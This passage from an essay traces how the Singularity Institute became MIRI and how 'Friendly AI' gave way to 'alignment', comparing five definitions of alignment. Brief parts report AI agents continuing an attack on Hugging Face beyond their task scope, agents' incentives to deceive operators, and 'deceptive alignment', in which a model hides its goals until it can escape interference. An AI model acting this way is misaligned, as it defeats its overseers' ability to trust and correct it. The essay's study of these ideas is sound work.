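| AI Risk Reduction Institute | Yes | Partly, since it doesn't say which risks | Probably | Yes, unless it builds AI |
| Institute for Machine Ethics | Partly | No, also covers simple systems | Yes | Partly |
| Center for Reducing Existential Risk | Partly, since it omits AI | No, covers other disasters | Probably | Yes |
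| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the names passes all four tests, because a name that tells a stranger what an organisation is for has to express some opinion about the subject, for example that AI is risky or that it could be friendly. People who reject the opinion, or find it silly, will then reject the organisation too. A name without an opinion offends nobody but tells people very little. "AI Risk Reduction Institute" perhaps does best in the table and, judging by the discussion, would have been a good choice for an institute that mainly wanted strangers to understand it.

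### The case for keeping the old name

Several readers thought the institute should keep its name. One argued that people interested in Kurzweil's singularity naturally came across the institute, and that some of them were intelligent, comfortable with strange ideas and used to thinking about the distant future. Another pointed out that there were many academic institutes for AI and that "Singularity" set this one apart. One critic had even thought better of the institute because he confused Yudkowsky with Kurzweil and believed that Yudkowsky had created character-recognition software.

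The name also had brand value, which a new name would have to build from nothing. One commenter therefore proposed splitting the institute. The old organisation would keep its name and its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, while most of the staff would move to a new body for AI risk. This was difficult because the Summit brought in a lot of the institute's revenue.

One commenter asked whether there was any rigorous evidence that the institute needed a new name, or whether it was about to make an expensive and risky move on the basis of "mere anecdote". The commenter suggested cheaper remedies, such as putting "Pioneering safe-AI research" at the top of the website and mentioning the dangers of AI earlier in the summary. Another reader would have written back to the AI researcher, agreed that Kurzweil's argument was poor and recommended something better to read. But that only works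 if the institute hears about the misunderstanding. It heard about this one because the possible supporter told someone, and it had no way to count the people who had lost interest without telling anyone.

The harshest critic in the discussion considered the institute a crank organisation and thought its name was useful because it let people recognise this easily. A blander name, in his view, would take that protection away. He said that in an honest renaming, people change their goals, make a plan and then look for words that describe it, whereas in a dishonest one they notice that a word has lost them a donor and look for another that won't. Someone who disliked his tone conceded that a move to a more euphemistic name does look suspicious. Another reader answered that the institute's mission was to reduce the risk from self-improving AI, so a name describing that mission would be more accurate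 than one that people associated with Kurzweil.

The critic's distinction is useful even if you don't share his opinion of the institute. His objection applies most strongly to a name like "Center for AI Safety", which could have suggested work on many kinds of AI that the institute had no plans to study. It applies much less to "AI Risk Reduction Institute", which describes what the staff believed more plainly than "Singularity Institute" does and would make it easier to dismiss them for their actual views.

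### The sale of the Summit

Muehlhauser had written that the institute would "almost certainly" not change its name within the next year. Before the end of 2012, however, it agreed to change its name as part of a sale.

The buyer was Singularity University, the teaching organisation associated with Kurzweil, which wanted the Singularity Summit. The conference regularly drew more than 800 people, according to *Singularity Summit*, MIRI's page about its history. Past speakers included Kurzweil, Bostrom, Chalmers and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit and would also acquire the "Singularity Institute" brand and the domain singularity.org. The institute would continue under another name and help to produce the Summit in some later years. Neither side's announcement mentioned a price.

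Muehlhauser said in the same press release that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000 and that a new name would prevent confusion between the two organisations. He put this more politely than he had on LessWrong. The release is inconsistent about who founded the Summit. Its first paragraph says the Singularity Institute did so in 2006, but a later passage names Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as the founders.

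An earlier change had probably made the confusion worse. The institute's full name was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), but by 2012 it had stopped using "for Artificial Intelligence". Readers joked that the word "for" was the problem, since the institute had been for AI before it was against it. The shorter name no longer suggested that the institute would promote AI, but as *The Singularity Wars* points out, it differed from "Singularity University" by only one word.

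The same post describes the sale as an application of the Coase theorem, an idea from economics. If two parties both want something and can bargain easily, it tends to go to whichever values it more, and the other is paid. "Singularity" was worth more to the university, whose students and speakers liked what it suggested, than to the institute, which kept having to explain that the word meant something else. The readers who said the name had brand value and those who said it was doing harm were therefore both right, and the institute could sell the name to a buyer it did not harm.

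The institute also had less use for the name by then. It had spent twelve years concentrating on building a movement, through the Summit and LessWrong among other things, and the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) declared this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to pay them. Most of the money from the Summit went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than daily operations. An eye-catching name helps a movement attract curious people, but an institute that wants to hire mathematicians has to care more about what they will think.

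It's hard to know whether the institute would have changed its name without the sale. Muehlhauser wanted to consider it, but he had said he was fond of the old name and expected others to be just as fond of it. The sale agreement meant he no longer had to persuade anyone that a change was necessary.

### "Machine Intelligence Research Institute"

The institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013, 55 days after the sale.

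MIRI expected complaints that its new name didn't describe its work in any detail, and replied that its market research had found this to be "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They had also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so its name should be very general. MIRI added that universities and independent research bodies had learned this long ago, and gave five examples, including the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study. The new name was also easy to spell and pronounce, and it suited MIRI's turn towards technical research.

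MIRI doesn't seem to have published how it did its market research. The announcement does not give the number of people asked, the questions, or the names that MIRI tested and rejected. It reports findings about researchers, but not about donors or the general public. The findings are still believable, because a scientist who joins an "AI Risk Reduction Institute" seems to have taken a side before doing any work, and colleagues may ask about it for years.

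The comparison with universities is less convincing. Two of the five examples, Stanford's and MIT's laboratories, have a famous university in their names, and a third, the Center for Intelligent Systems, belonged to Berkeley. The Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study were already famous for their work. A general name does such places little harm because people already know what they are. That doesn't mean it would be harmless for a small, little-known institute, and picking out well-known bodies with general names doesn't show that the names helped them.

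The argument about changing activities is better, because the institute's own history supports it. According to the press release about the sale, its original purpose in 2000 was to investigate the science and ethics of self-improving AI. It then spent years running a conference and a discussion site and teaching rationality, and gave up two of those within a few months. A specific name might have gone out of date several times.

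*The Singularity Wars* supports the new name for a reason that MIRI's announcement doesn't mention. The post attributes the software industry's taboo against the phrase "artificial intelligence" to the AI winter, a collapse of funding and confidence. It describes a company, co-founded by someone with a master's degree in AI, where nobody used the phrase even internally. According to the post, "machine intelligence" had none of these associations because people rarely said it, and the institute had managed "to ditch two taboo words at once".

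The post also raises the main objection, that the name is perhaps too broad and "could serve for any AI research group". MIRI wanted to make a good intelligence explosion more likely and a bad one less likely, not to develop machine intelligence as fast as possible, but a newcomer could not tell that from its name. MIRI therefore chose a name that fails the first two tests in exchange for doing well on the last two. The proposer of "Center for Advanced AI Research" had recommended much the same trade-off, also using the Institute for Advanced Study as a model.

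MIRI's name change was partly honest by the standard of its harshest critic. MIRI gave up the conference and the rationality teaching, put more of its money into research, and then chose a name with "research" in it. But its mission, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", had not changed. The new name describes this mission less clearly than most of the alternatives would have, though it does avoid suggesting that MIRI works on car safety.

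The institute also changed how it described its work. In November 2012 four people, including Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, spent a week there working on the mathematics of systems that reason about themselves. The December newsletter reported this as "A Week of Friendly AI Math". MIRI's *March Newsletter* described the same week as "(what we now call) the 1st MIRI Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection". A logician would learn more about the mathematics from the second title and would have no reason to feel embarrassed about attending, but only the first title mentions Friendly AI, the purpose of the work.

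In practice, people mostly say "MIRI". *Three common mistakes when naming an org or project*, a post by someone who has founded four organisations, advises founders to assume that people will shorten any name of more than two or three syllables. "MIRI" has two syllables and no meaning of its own in English, so what it suggests to people depends largely on what the organisation does. The breadth of the full name therefore matters less than it seems to. The acronym had a small drawback, since the institute couldn't get the address miri.org and used intelligence.org instead. The earlier acronym, SIAI, had a worse problem, because siai.org belonged to the Self Insurance Association of Illinois. *The Singularity Wars* describes its author visiting that site by accident for months.

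The institute gave up a well-known conference, the income from it, and a web address it had only recently acquired. Its media director, Michael Anissimov, left in January 2013, which Muehlhauser attributed to the sale and to major changes in how MIRI communicated with the public. However, a commenter on *The Singularity Wars* said he was now more likely to donate, because he had found it bizarre that the institute gave stage time to people who didn't really agree with it.

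The benefits are harder to measure. The institute's winter fundraiser met its goal and raised $230,000, but it began on the day of the sale and ended ten days before anyone announced the new name. Testing Muehlhauser's original worry would require comparing how many researchers replied to the institute's letters, or applied for its jobs, before and after the change. Even then, the effect of the name would be hard to separate from that of the turn to research, which happened at the same time.

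### Other organisations take the rejected names

Two organisations later had names identical or very close to two of Muehlhauser's four candidates. Neither seems to have explained whether its name came from the 2012 list, and both names are plain enough for people to have thought of them independently. A conference in December 2012 already had a series of talks called "AGI Impacts".

The first was AI Impacts, which Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace started in 2014. AI Impacts, which was based at MIRI, surveyed machine learning researchers about the future of their field, estimated how much computer hardware would match a human brain, and looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. The complaint in 2012 had been that "impacts" did not make clear what the institute wanted. That ambiguity matters less for an organisation that makes forecasts, since a forecaster should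 be neutral about the answer. The name also dropped the word "Research", as one LessWrong reader had recommended, so it no longer read like a sentence.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) followed in 2022, directed by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. CAIS's *About us* gives its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI and compares those risks with pandemics and nuclear war, but gives no reason for the name. Some of the old objections to the name had weakened by then. Critics could no longer say that it referred to something that didn't exist. CAIS reports that some 600 leading AI researchers and public figures signed its statement on AI risk. It also does a good deal of work on existing systems, such as making them more reliable and secure, which partly answers the critic who said in 2012 that an organization with this name ought to study the AI of its own day.

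His objection about scope still holds, because "AI safety" covers more than the dangers that worried Muehlhauser. Stanford University has a centre with almost the same name. The Stanford Center for AI Safety aims to develop rigorous techniques for building trustworthy systems and so help society adopt them. Its first members included specialists in proving mathematically that software and hardware will behave as intended, and one of its researchers works on algorithms for controlling groups of autonomous aircraft, robots and self-driving cars.

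## From "Friendly AI" to "alignment": replacing the name of the problem

When the Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013, it still called its subject Friendly AI. The phrase had been part of the institute's mission from the beginning. Its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave that mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In late 2014, MIRI dropped the term and began writing about "alignment" instead.

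### What "Friendly" meant

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far more intelligent than people. He wrote that "Friendly" did not imply any particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. A Friendly AI therefore need not like people or be sociable.

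His examples are far from the everyday meaning of "friendly". He imagined a planet where people have violent political quarrels over which side of the road to drive on. A Friendly AI directing traffic there would send cars to whichever side led to fewer accidents. He also allowed that a Friendly AI might conceivably kill someone, and compared this to a doctor giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it.

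Rob Bensinger of MIRI later summed up the 2001 concept as good behaviour, regardless of how people achieve it. This is nearly right, but Yudkowsky ruled out solutions that depend on limiting the AI's intelligence or giving it false beliefs, because he expected them to fail in the long term. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force, and he was much more open-minded about its internal workings than about confining it.

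Yudkowsky's glossary gave "Friendly AI" three senses: the field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is currently Friendly. In 2009, eight years after he introduced the term, editors who knew it well were still disagreeing on LessWrong's wiki entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* about whether an AI could count as Friendly by luck. One thought that good effects were not enough, since the design had to make them very probable. Another agreed to edit the entry, and a third reversed the edit, saying that "you can't get there by luck" was a conclusion to argue for and did not belong in the definition. The editors also discussed an AI that tosses a fair coin and destroys humanity if it lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the AI might be Friendly in the glossary's third sense but not in its second.

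Newcomers had a harder time with the term because its technical meaning depended on a capital F, which is lost in speech. Yudkowsky also used the capital in related words, including "unFriendly" and "Friendship", his name for the design features that make an AI Friendly. Taking the word to mean niceness was understandable, because *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, explained it as "nice rather than hostile" and contrasted it with the evil machines in *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

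People remember the complaint that "friendly AI" was confusing. LessWrong readers in 2012 had expected outsiders to imagine androids built for companionship. In 2025, a commenter on *Alignment*, a post on the language blog Language Log, recalled that the term's meaning was fairly different from the plain one, "which confused people", and that Yudkowsky therefore switched to "aligned". Outsiders may well have found the name naive too, since it sounds as if its users got their worries from films and hope that the robots will be kind. But nobody involved in the change seems to have given naivety as the reason. Bensinger says only that MIRI wanted a new term because the field was becoming "a Real Thing", which suggests that MIRI cared how the name would sound to researchers who had not spent years on LessWrong.

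A change in MIRI's plans may also have made the name "Friendly AI" fit less well. Yudkowsky's favourite solution had been "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and then combines their wishes fairly. "Friendly" suits a machine meant to look after everybody. Because of the rise of deep learning, MIRI came to think that this plan was too ambitious for a first superhuman AI, and that such an AI should do something much more limited. Bensinger thinks this change gradually affected how MIRI used the word "alignment", but he doesn't claim it was why MIRI chose the word.

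### "Control", "safety" and "robust and beneficial"

Bostrom's "control problem", which covered both shaping an AI's goals and limiting its powers, was the obvious replacement for "Friendly AI". Bensinger recalls that MIRI disliked the term, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, who was also looking for a new one.

Yudkowsky (2015) explained the objection to "control" in *AI alignment*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital. The word can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and people had to "wrestle with it". He had long had this worry, since one part of *Creating Friendly AI* is titled "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude".

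You could reply that the situation *is* adversarial unless somebody changes that. MIRI itself argued in its December 2014 agenda that most goals would put a superintelligent agent at odds with human interests and give it incentives to deceive its operators. I doubt Yudkowsky would have disputed this.

He objected to "control" because it draws attention to what people would have to do after getting an AI's direction wrong, and he wanted them to settle that direction while they were building the AI.

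Yudkowsky objected to "AI safety" because it makes the work sound like an addition to the real job. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge, and inspections and safety margins are part of ordinary bridge engineering. He argued that people likewise should not build an advanced AI first and then look for a way to make it produce good outcomes. The comparison is imperfect because an AI with the wrong goal may still work extremely well as an AI, whereas a bridge that collapses has failed as a bridge. Companies can therefore treat building an AI and making its outcomes good as separate jobs, even if they shouldn't. Yudkowsky wanted a name that matched his recommendation for how people should organise the field.

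Yudkowsky listed "robust and beneficial AI" among the field's other names without criticising it. The name is grammatically awkward because it describes the AI people want rather than a problem, and it is hard to say that someone works on "robust and beneficial". It also excludes very little, because almost everyone who builds an AI thinks it will be beneficial.

"Alignment" was meant to convey pointing an AI in a direction, as people have to point a rocket once they have built it. This fits badly with the bridge image, since the pointing comes after the building. But the word avoids suggesting a struggle, and it has noun, verb and adjective forms.

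These arguments may not be the ones that persuaded MIRI in 2014. The Arbital page dates from 26 March 2015, but Yudkowsky was still revising it in January 2017, and he seems to have added the criticisms of "control" and "safety" in a later revision. In the earliest wording, "value alignment theory" and "AI alignment theory" were equivalent names. The first name still appears in GreaterWrong's copy of Arbital's *AI alignment*, where the pages listed underneath include "Researchers in value alignment theory" and a "Glossary (Value Alignment Theory)".

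### October to December 2014

The change itself took less than nine weeks:

- On 23 October, MIRI's drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI".
- In November, Russell published an essay about the problem of value alignment.
- By 20 November, the drafts used "aligned AI".
- On 23 December, MIRI released the agenda under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

The two draft dates come from Bensinger, who reported them some years later. The release date is easier to confirm because it appears both in MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), and in *Revisions*, MIRI's list of papers it edited after putting them online.

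Russell's essay contained the phrase "the value alignment problem" and also used "aligned" as an ordinary adjective. Taylor (2016), a MIRI paper, quotes his warning that the objective people give a machine "may not be perfectly aligned" with human values. MIRI's drafts had also used the adjective before the switch, in phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". That autumn, Russell and MIRI turned a word they already used into the name of the subject.

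*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or just "aligned", if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The introduction doesn't mention Friendly AI. The definition is close to Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI, but it refers to the system's goals instead of its actions.

They divided the work into three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. The first offered the most research questions they could already work on. They called an agent that meets this challenge "alignable", meaning that people could align it once they knew which goals to give it. "Friendly" has no convenient form with a similar meaning. An AI that would faithfully pursue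 any goal, good or bad, is not yet Friendly, but knowing how to build one would be a good deal of progress.

On 15 July 2016, MIRI retitled the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a second agenda it had started, on machine learning. The old and new titles both included "aligning", so the change was unrelated to giving up "Friendly AI". The retitled paper appeared in 2017 in the anthology *The Technological Singularity*.

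Retitling the paper made its history harder to follow. Someone tracing the word "alignment" found only the 2017 version and concluded the original was no longer online. Bensinger supplied a link and set up the list of revisions so others could find old versions.

### Why MIRI dropped "value"

Russell's phrase was "value alignment", and MIRI shortened it on purpose. Bensinger has given two reasons.

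The first reason is that MIRI didn't want people to mistake one part of the problem for the whole. Only one of the six supporting papers MIRI released with its agenda was about value learning, the problem of getting an AI to learn what people care about. The others dealt with corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction), decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself, and models of the world that include the agent. A student who heard "value alignment" might reasonably have thought that these five papers belonged to another subject. Yudkowsky made the same distinction on Arbital, using "value alignment problem" only for the main subproblem of aligning an AI's preferences with human ones, perhaps in an idealised form.

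Bensinger's second reason is that "value alignment" can sound like a negotiation in which humans and AIs try to reconcile their values. In ordinary speech, "values" mostly refers to human values, and Yudkowsky had used the word specifically for humanity's true preferences. "Goals" and "preferences" are more neutral words for whatever an AI pursues.

The first reason is the better one, because it refers to work that MIRI was doing. But MIRI was slow to act on it consistently. In July 2016 it announced the machine-learning agenda as "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which it now lists without "Value". Dropping "value" also left the name incomplete, because the shorter name doesn't specify what AI should be aligned with.

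The longer name might have exposed a disagreement sooner. According to Bensinger, it gradually became clear that Russell and MIRI had understood "Friendly AI" differently. Russell took it to mean giving an AI good goals that defer to humans, while MIRI meant any technical work that leads to good outcomes, including limits on what the AI can do. They agreed on a new name without noticing this difference, so the disagreement carried over to the new name.

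### Who coined the term?

Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Yudkowsky's Arbital page also credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem". But another participant in the discussion about the word's origin asked Russell at an event and reported that he said he had not coined the name.

The word "alignment" may also have come from Yudkowsky. One person remembers him asking on Facebook for a good name for the field, which would fit with his choosing the word. The commenter on Language Log thought it came from him "or at least someone in his circles", but wasn't sure. Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in a 2002 AI conference paper, but hardly anyone cited it, and nobody has shown that Russell or MIRI had read it.

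The two main accounts are compatible. Russell could have suggested a phrase he had picked up elsewhere, and so be right that he didn't coin it. He may also have been answering a slightly different question, because "value alignment" and "AI alignment" are separate names and MIRI shortened the first to the second. The dates don't show which explanation is correct. MIRI's drafts had changed by the month Russell's essay came out, so the word could have reached MIRI through the essay or through an earlier conversation.

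The conversation is known only from people's memories, and Bensinger warned readers to treat his history with some skepticism. He had shown it to Nate Soares, who co-wrote the agenda, and Soares said after a quick look that it didn't quite match his recollections. It seems fair to credit Russell with proposing "value alignment" to MIRI and MIRI with making "AI alignment" the name of a field, though it is still unknown who first put the words together.

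Russell never used the word consistently. He later wrote about "robustly beneficial" and then "provably beneficial" AI, and the subtitle of his 2019 book includes "the problem of control", very close to the name he and MIRI had both wanted to avoid.

### How the word spread

Outside MIRI, the new term first appeared mostly in descriptions of MIRI's work. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015), a March post on the Future of Life Institute's website, described the aim as AI systems "reliably aligned with human interests". "Control" remained in use elsewhere. Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on its mathematics in 2012, used Bostrom's term in the title of his blog, *AI Control*.

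Christiano changed his mind in 2017, after several people had told him they disliked "control". Bensinger started an email thread with about a dozen people who often used the word "alignment", and suggested that they treat "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem". Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology and went along with the others. He renamed the blog *AI Alignment*, and its new web address dates from the same year. But he understood Bensinger's proposal more narrowly than Bensinger had intended, so people still used the word in different senses.

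They later disagreed about whose sense was older. Christiano at first believed he had moved to the new address before Yudkowsky wrote the Arbital page, because Arbital showed no date and the Internet Archive had no copy from before late 2017. He withdrew the claim when someone showed him evidence of an earlier version.

The word "alignment" became much more visible in 2018. The researcher Rohin Shah started a newsletter with the word in its title in April, and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, opened in July. In October 2020 Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought the term to general readers. By then OpenAI and DeepMind were using it too. Since Russell had moved on to other phrases, most of these uses probably come at least partly from MIRI's.

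Wikipedia adopted "alignment" more slowly. In April 2020 its editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in their coverage, and they later renamed the article from "AI Control Problem" to "AI Alignment". An editor who revised the article the year after that approved of the new title but noted that the text was still written for the old, more general one. Bensinger had proposed the two terms as synonyms, but this editor thought that changing the title required changing the contents.

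Serious people were already comfortable with the term "alignment", which gave it an advantage over "Friendly AI". In 2025 the AAAI, a leading association of AI researchers, announced a special track on AI alignment for its next conference, with topics ranging from reward modelling to governance and superintelligence. It would probably not have announced the same track under the name "Friendly AI".

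The word was respectable partly because it was so common. Language Log compared the number of Google Scholar hits for "alignment" and for "results", a word researchers can hardly avoid. "Alignment" had about a tenth as many hits in 1970–1974, 1.6 times as many in 2010–2014, and about half as many in 2020–2024. These counts are rough and include every sense of the word, but they suggest that "alignment" was already popular in research, for reasons unconnected with AI, when MIRI adopted it.

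Newcomers can read "alignment" in several other senses. The Language Log post connected the word with the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which a character's alignment may be lawful or chaotic, good or evil. One commenter thought of car tyres, and another of a manager who had said "I am totally aligned with you". A third understood the AI sense but rejected it, because he thought the people who deploy AI systems needed aligning, not the systems themselves.

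## What "alignment" means: five definitions compared

To say that one thing is aligned is to say that it agrees with another. Anyone who speaks of AI alignment therefore has to answer two questions, which Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, put at the start of their paper: what are people aligning, and with what? The name no longer contained an answer to the second question once MIRI had shortened "value alignment" to "AI alignment". People have since supplied at least five:

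- **Value alignment** (Russell): the machine's objective matches human values.
- **Outcome alignment** (Yudkowsky): running the machine turns out well.
- **Operators' interests** (MIRI, 2016): the machine's behaviour serves the people who operate it.
- **Intent alignment** (Christiano, 2018): the machine is trying to do what its operator wants.
- **Fine-tuning** (AI companies): the model's answers are helpful, truthful and inoffensive.

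### Values, outcomes, interests and intentions

Russell explained value alignment in an essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers. The usual aim in AI is to maximise expected utility. A utility function scores every possible outcome, and the machine picks the action with the highest average score, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Russell complained that researchers worked hard on the maximising but took the utility function as given. However well a machine maximises, its decisions may seem "ineffably stupid" to an ordinary human if its utility function is badly aligned with human values. Researchers then tend to say that the decisions were great and only the utility function was wrong, though nobody would accept that excuse from a person.

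Russell proposed, as a remedy, that machines learn the function by watching people. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable to the owner in some circumstances, without coming to want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned this idea into a formal definition. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at the start what the human finds rewarding. For instance, they might cook together and score only if they make the meal the human had in mind. The paper proves that a human who acts as if alone is not playing optimally, since slowing down to teach the robot can earn more reward. Under this definition, value alignment is something the human and robot achieve together, not simply a feature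 of the robot.

The definitions are less clear about whose values count. Russell's essay refers to "human values" in general, though he admits that these vary by region. The 2016 paper refers to the humans in the robot's environment. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which studies the same game, refers to the objectives of the robot's end-users, a narrower group than the one Russell described a few years earlier.

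Yudkowsky defined alignment on Arbital as the research topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He described "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for complicated ideas still under debate. The definition describes a field, in which he included the dispute over how quickly an AI might gain abilities, though that dispute isn't about anyone's goals. Applying the definition to a particular machine means asking whether running it would produce good outcomes. Any technical means of ensuring this counts, including limits on what the machine can do. Arbital had a separate and much more demanding definition of a "totally aligned" agent, one that can work out the exact value of any well-described outcome.

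In MIRI's machine-learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to make a system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators". For example, a team that asks a system to plan the search for a Parkinson's cure might approve of a plan to rent more computers, but not of a plan to build so many robotic laboratories that they damage the biosphere. To get acceptable plans, the researchers proposed specifying the objective better, or building systems that avoid serious damage even when the objective is slightly wrong. They also sought unusually strong guarantees, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

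The agenda used other standards besides the operators' interests. Elsewhere it called for systems to follow their operators' intentions "without posing risks to society at large", and it also mentioned the designers' intentions. These standards can all conflict, as a tobacco company's interests, its instructions and the good of society can.

In 2018, Christiano proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared A to a human assistant who is doing their best but may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned because it was trying to get what H wanted.

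Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise", partly because of the word "trying". A machine may not be trying to achieve what its training rewarded, just as few people try to have as many children as possible even though evolution selected humans for reproductive success. He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic, and he considered working out its meaning part of the alignment problem. By 2021, when he appeared on the podcast AXRP, he was using the more specific name "intent alignment".

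Rohin Shah's comment on Christiano's definition is the best defence of it. Researchers had usually divided the problem into defining the right behaviour and then optimising for it, but a small error in defining the behaviour can lead to disaster when optimisation is strong. Christiano's definition divides the problem into motivation and competence. A well-motivated but incompetent system will make mistakes, though these are much less likely to cause human extinction. Shah conceded that the new division was informal and that little work had yet used it.

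### How AI companies use the word

Companies had little need for the word "alignment" until they had large language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came before ChatGPT, predicted the next piece of text and did not follow instructions. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a Substack essay by an AI safety researcher, explains that a user could get it to translate "apple" into French by starting a list of fruit with their translations and letting the model continue. Further training turned it into a product that followed instructions. According to the essay, problems that many AI researchers had considered silly suddenly became central to their field. "Alignment" then came to mean getting language models to do what people want, which is different from getting them to want to do it.

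OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the model that resulted from this training, is an early example of the new usage. Jha and colleagues quote its statement that language models can give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers, and that such models "are not aligned with their users". They class this usage as one form of a broader notion, Task Reliability, which counts any output short of the most competent possible as misalignment. In this sense, researchers can "align" an image model by making its captions more accurate.

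Many people in AI risk thought that this was a different subject. *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, a post on the term, says people would generally agree, except for employees of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions better is a matter of capability. This is too hasty, because GPT-3 could already translate the fruit. The training added something closer to willingness than to skill, and Christiano's definition is about willingness. The complaint is stronger for untruthful answers. A model may give one because it lacks the correct information, and teaching it more facts would not make it more aligned in Christiano's sense. InstructGPT's list mixes faults of willingness with faults of capability.

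By 2026 the companies were using the word in at least two ways, one of them commercial. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), companies market "value-aligned" products to governments around the world, and one parliament chose Anthropic's model because the company claimed that its training method made the model value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated.

The other use was in accounts of things going wrong. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that recent definitions from OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment even if it does no harm. METR described the attack on Hugging Face as a "misalignment incident". Some of the agents had written that the attack was outside the intended scope of their task, and then continued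 with it. This use is fairly close to Christiano's, although a harmless misunderstanding might also count as "unintended behaviour", and it has nothing to do with politeness. Because the two uses differ, a company could sell a model as aligned and later report a misalignment incident involving the same model without contradicting itself.

### Four test cases

The table applies the five definitions to four imaginary systems. Some entries require interpretation, particularly for outcome alignment, because Yudkowsky was defining a field rather than a property.

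| Definition | An assistant that sincerely tries to help but makes mistakes | A system that faithfully serves a malicious operator | A system with bad goals that cannot act on them | A polite chatbot with unknown goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Aligned, if only its knowledge is at fault | Misaligned with humanity, aligned with its user | Misaligned | Unknown |
| Outcome alignment | Depends on how bad the mistakes are | Misaligned | Aligned, while the restraints work | Unknown |
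| Operators' interests | Misaligned, if the mistakes are significant | Aligned, unless risks to society count | Aligned, while the restraints work | Unknown |
| Intent alignment | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned | Unknown |
| Fine-tuning | Misaligned, so far as its answers are wrong | Partly aligned: helpful, but perhaps not inoffensive | Aligned, if its answers are good | Aligned |

The definitions don't agree on any of the four. Christiano would call a sincere assistant aligned even if it recommended the wrong dose of a medicine, and would attribute the error to a gap in its knowledge. The same assistant is not aligned by InstructGPT's standard, because its answer was untrue.

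A newcomer will probably take "aligned" as praise, so the case of a malicious operator is the one most likely to mislead them. Christiano's definition applies whether or not H deserves help. He explicitly left out the problem of deciding which thing is right, so a system that faithfully helps a poisoner is intent-aligned with the poisoner.

Definitions based on motive and definitions based on results differ on the restrained system. Christiano deliberately excluded locking an AI in a secure box, which Bostrom's "control problem" had included. In the email discussion that led him to give up the term "control", someone had suggested a compromise that covered both correcting the incentives of an AI that isn't trying to do what people want and limiting the damage it does. Christiano thought the choice made little practical difference, because almost all of MIRI's work fitted his narrower definition.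 MIRI's 2016 agenda was compatible with some temporary restraints, but it described a solution as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system never discovering some fact or never thinking of some strategy.

We can tell whether the polite chatbot is aligned only under the fine-tuning definition, because that definition concerns only the chatbot's answers. Under the other definitions, politeness is weak evidence of alignment, since a machine that was hiding its goals until it could pursue them without interference would also be polite. Researchers call this "deceptive alignment", which is confusing if you don't know that a deceptively aligned system is misaligned.

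### Krueger's argument that alignment is not survival

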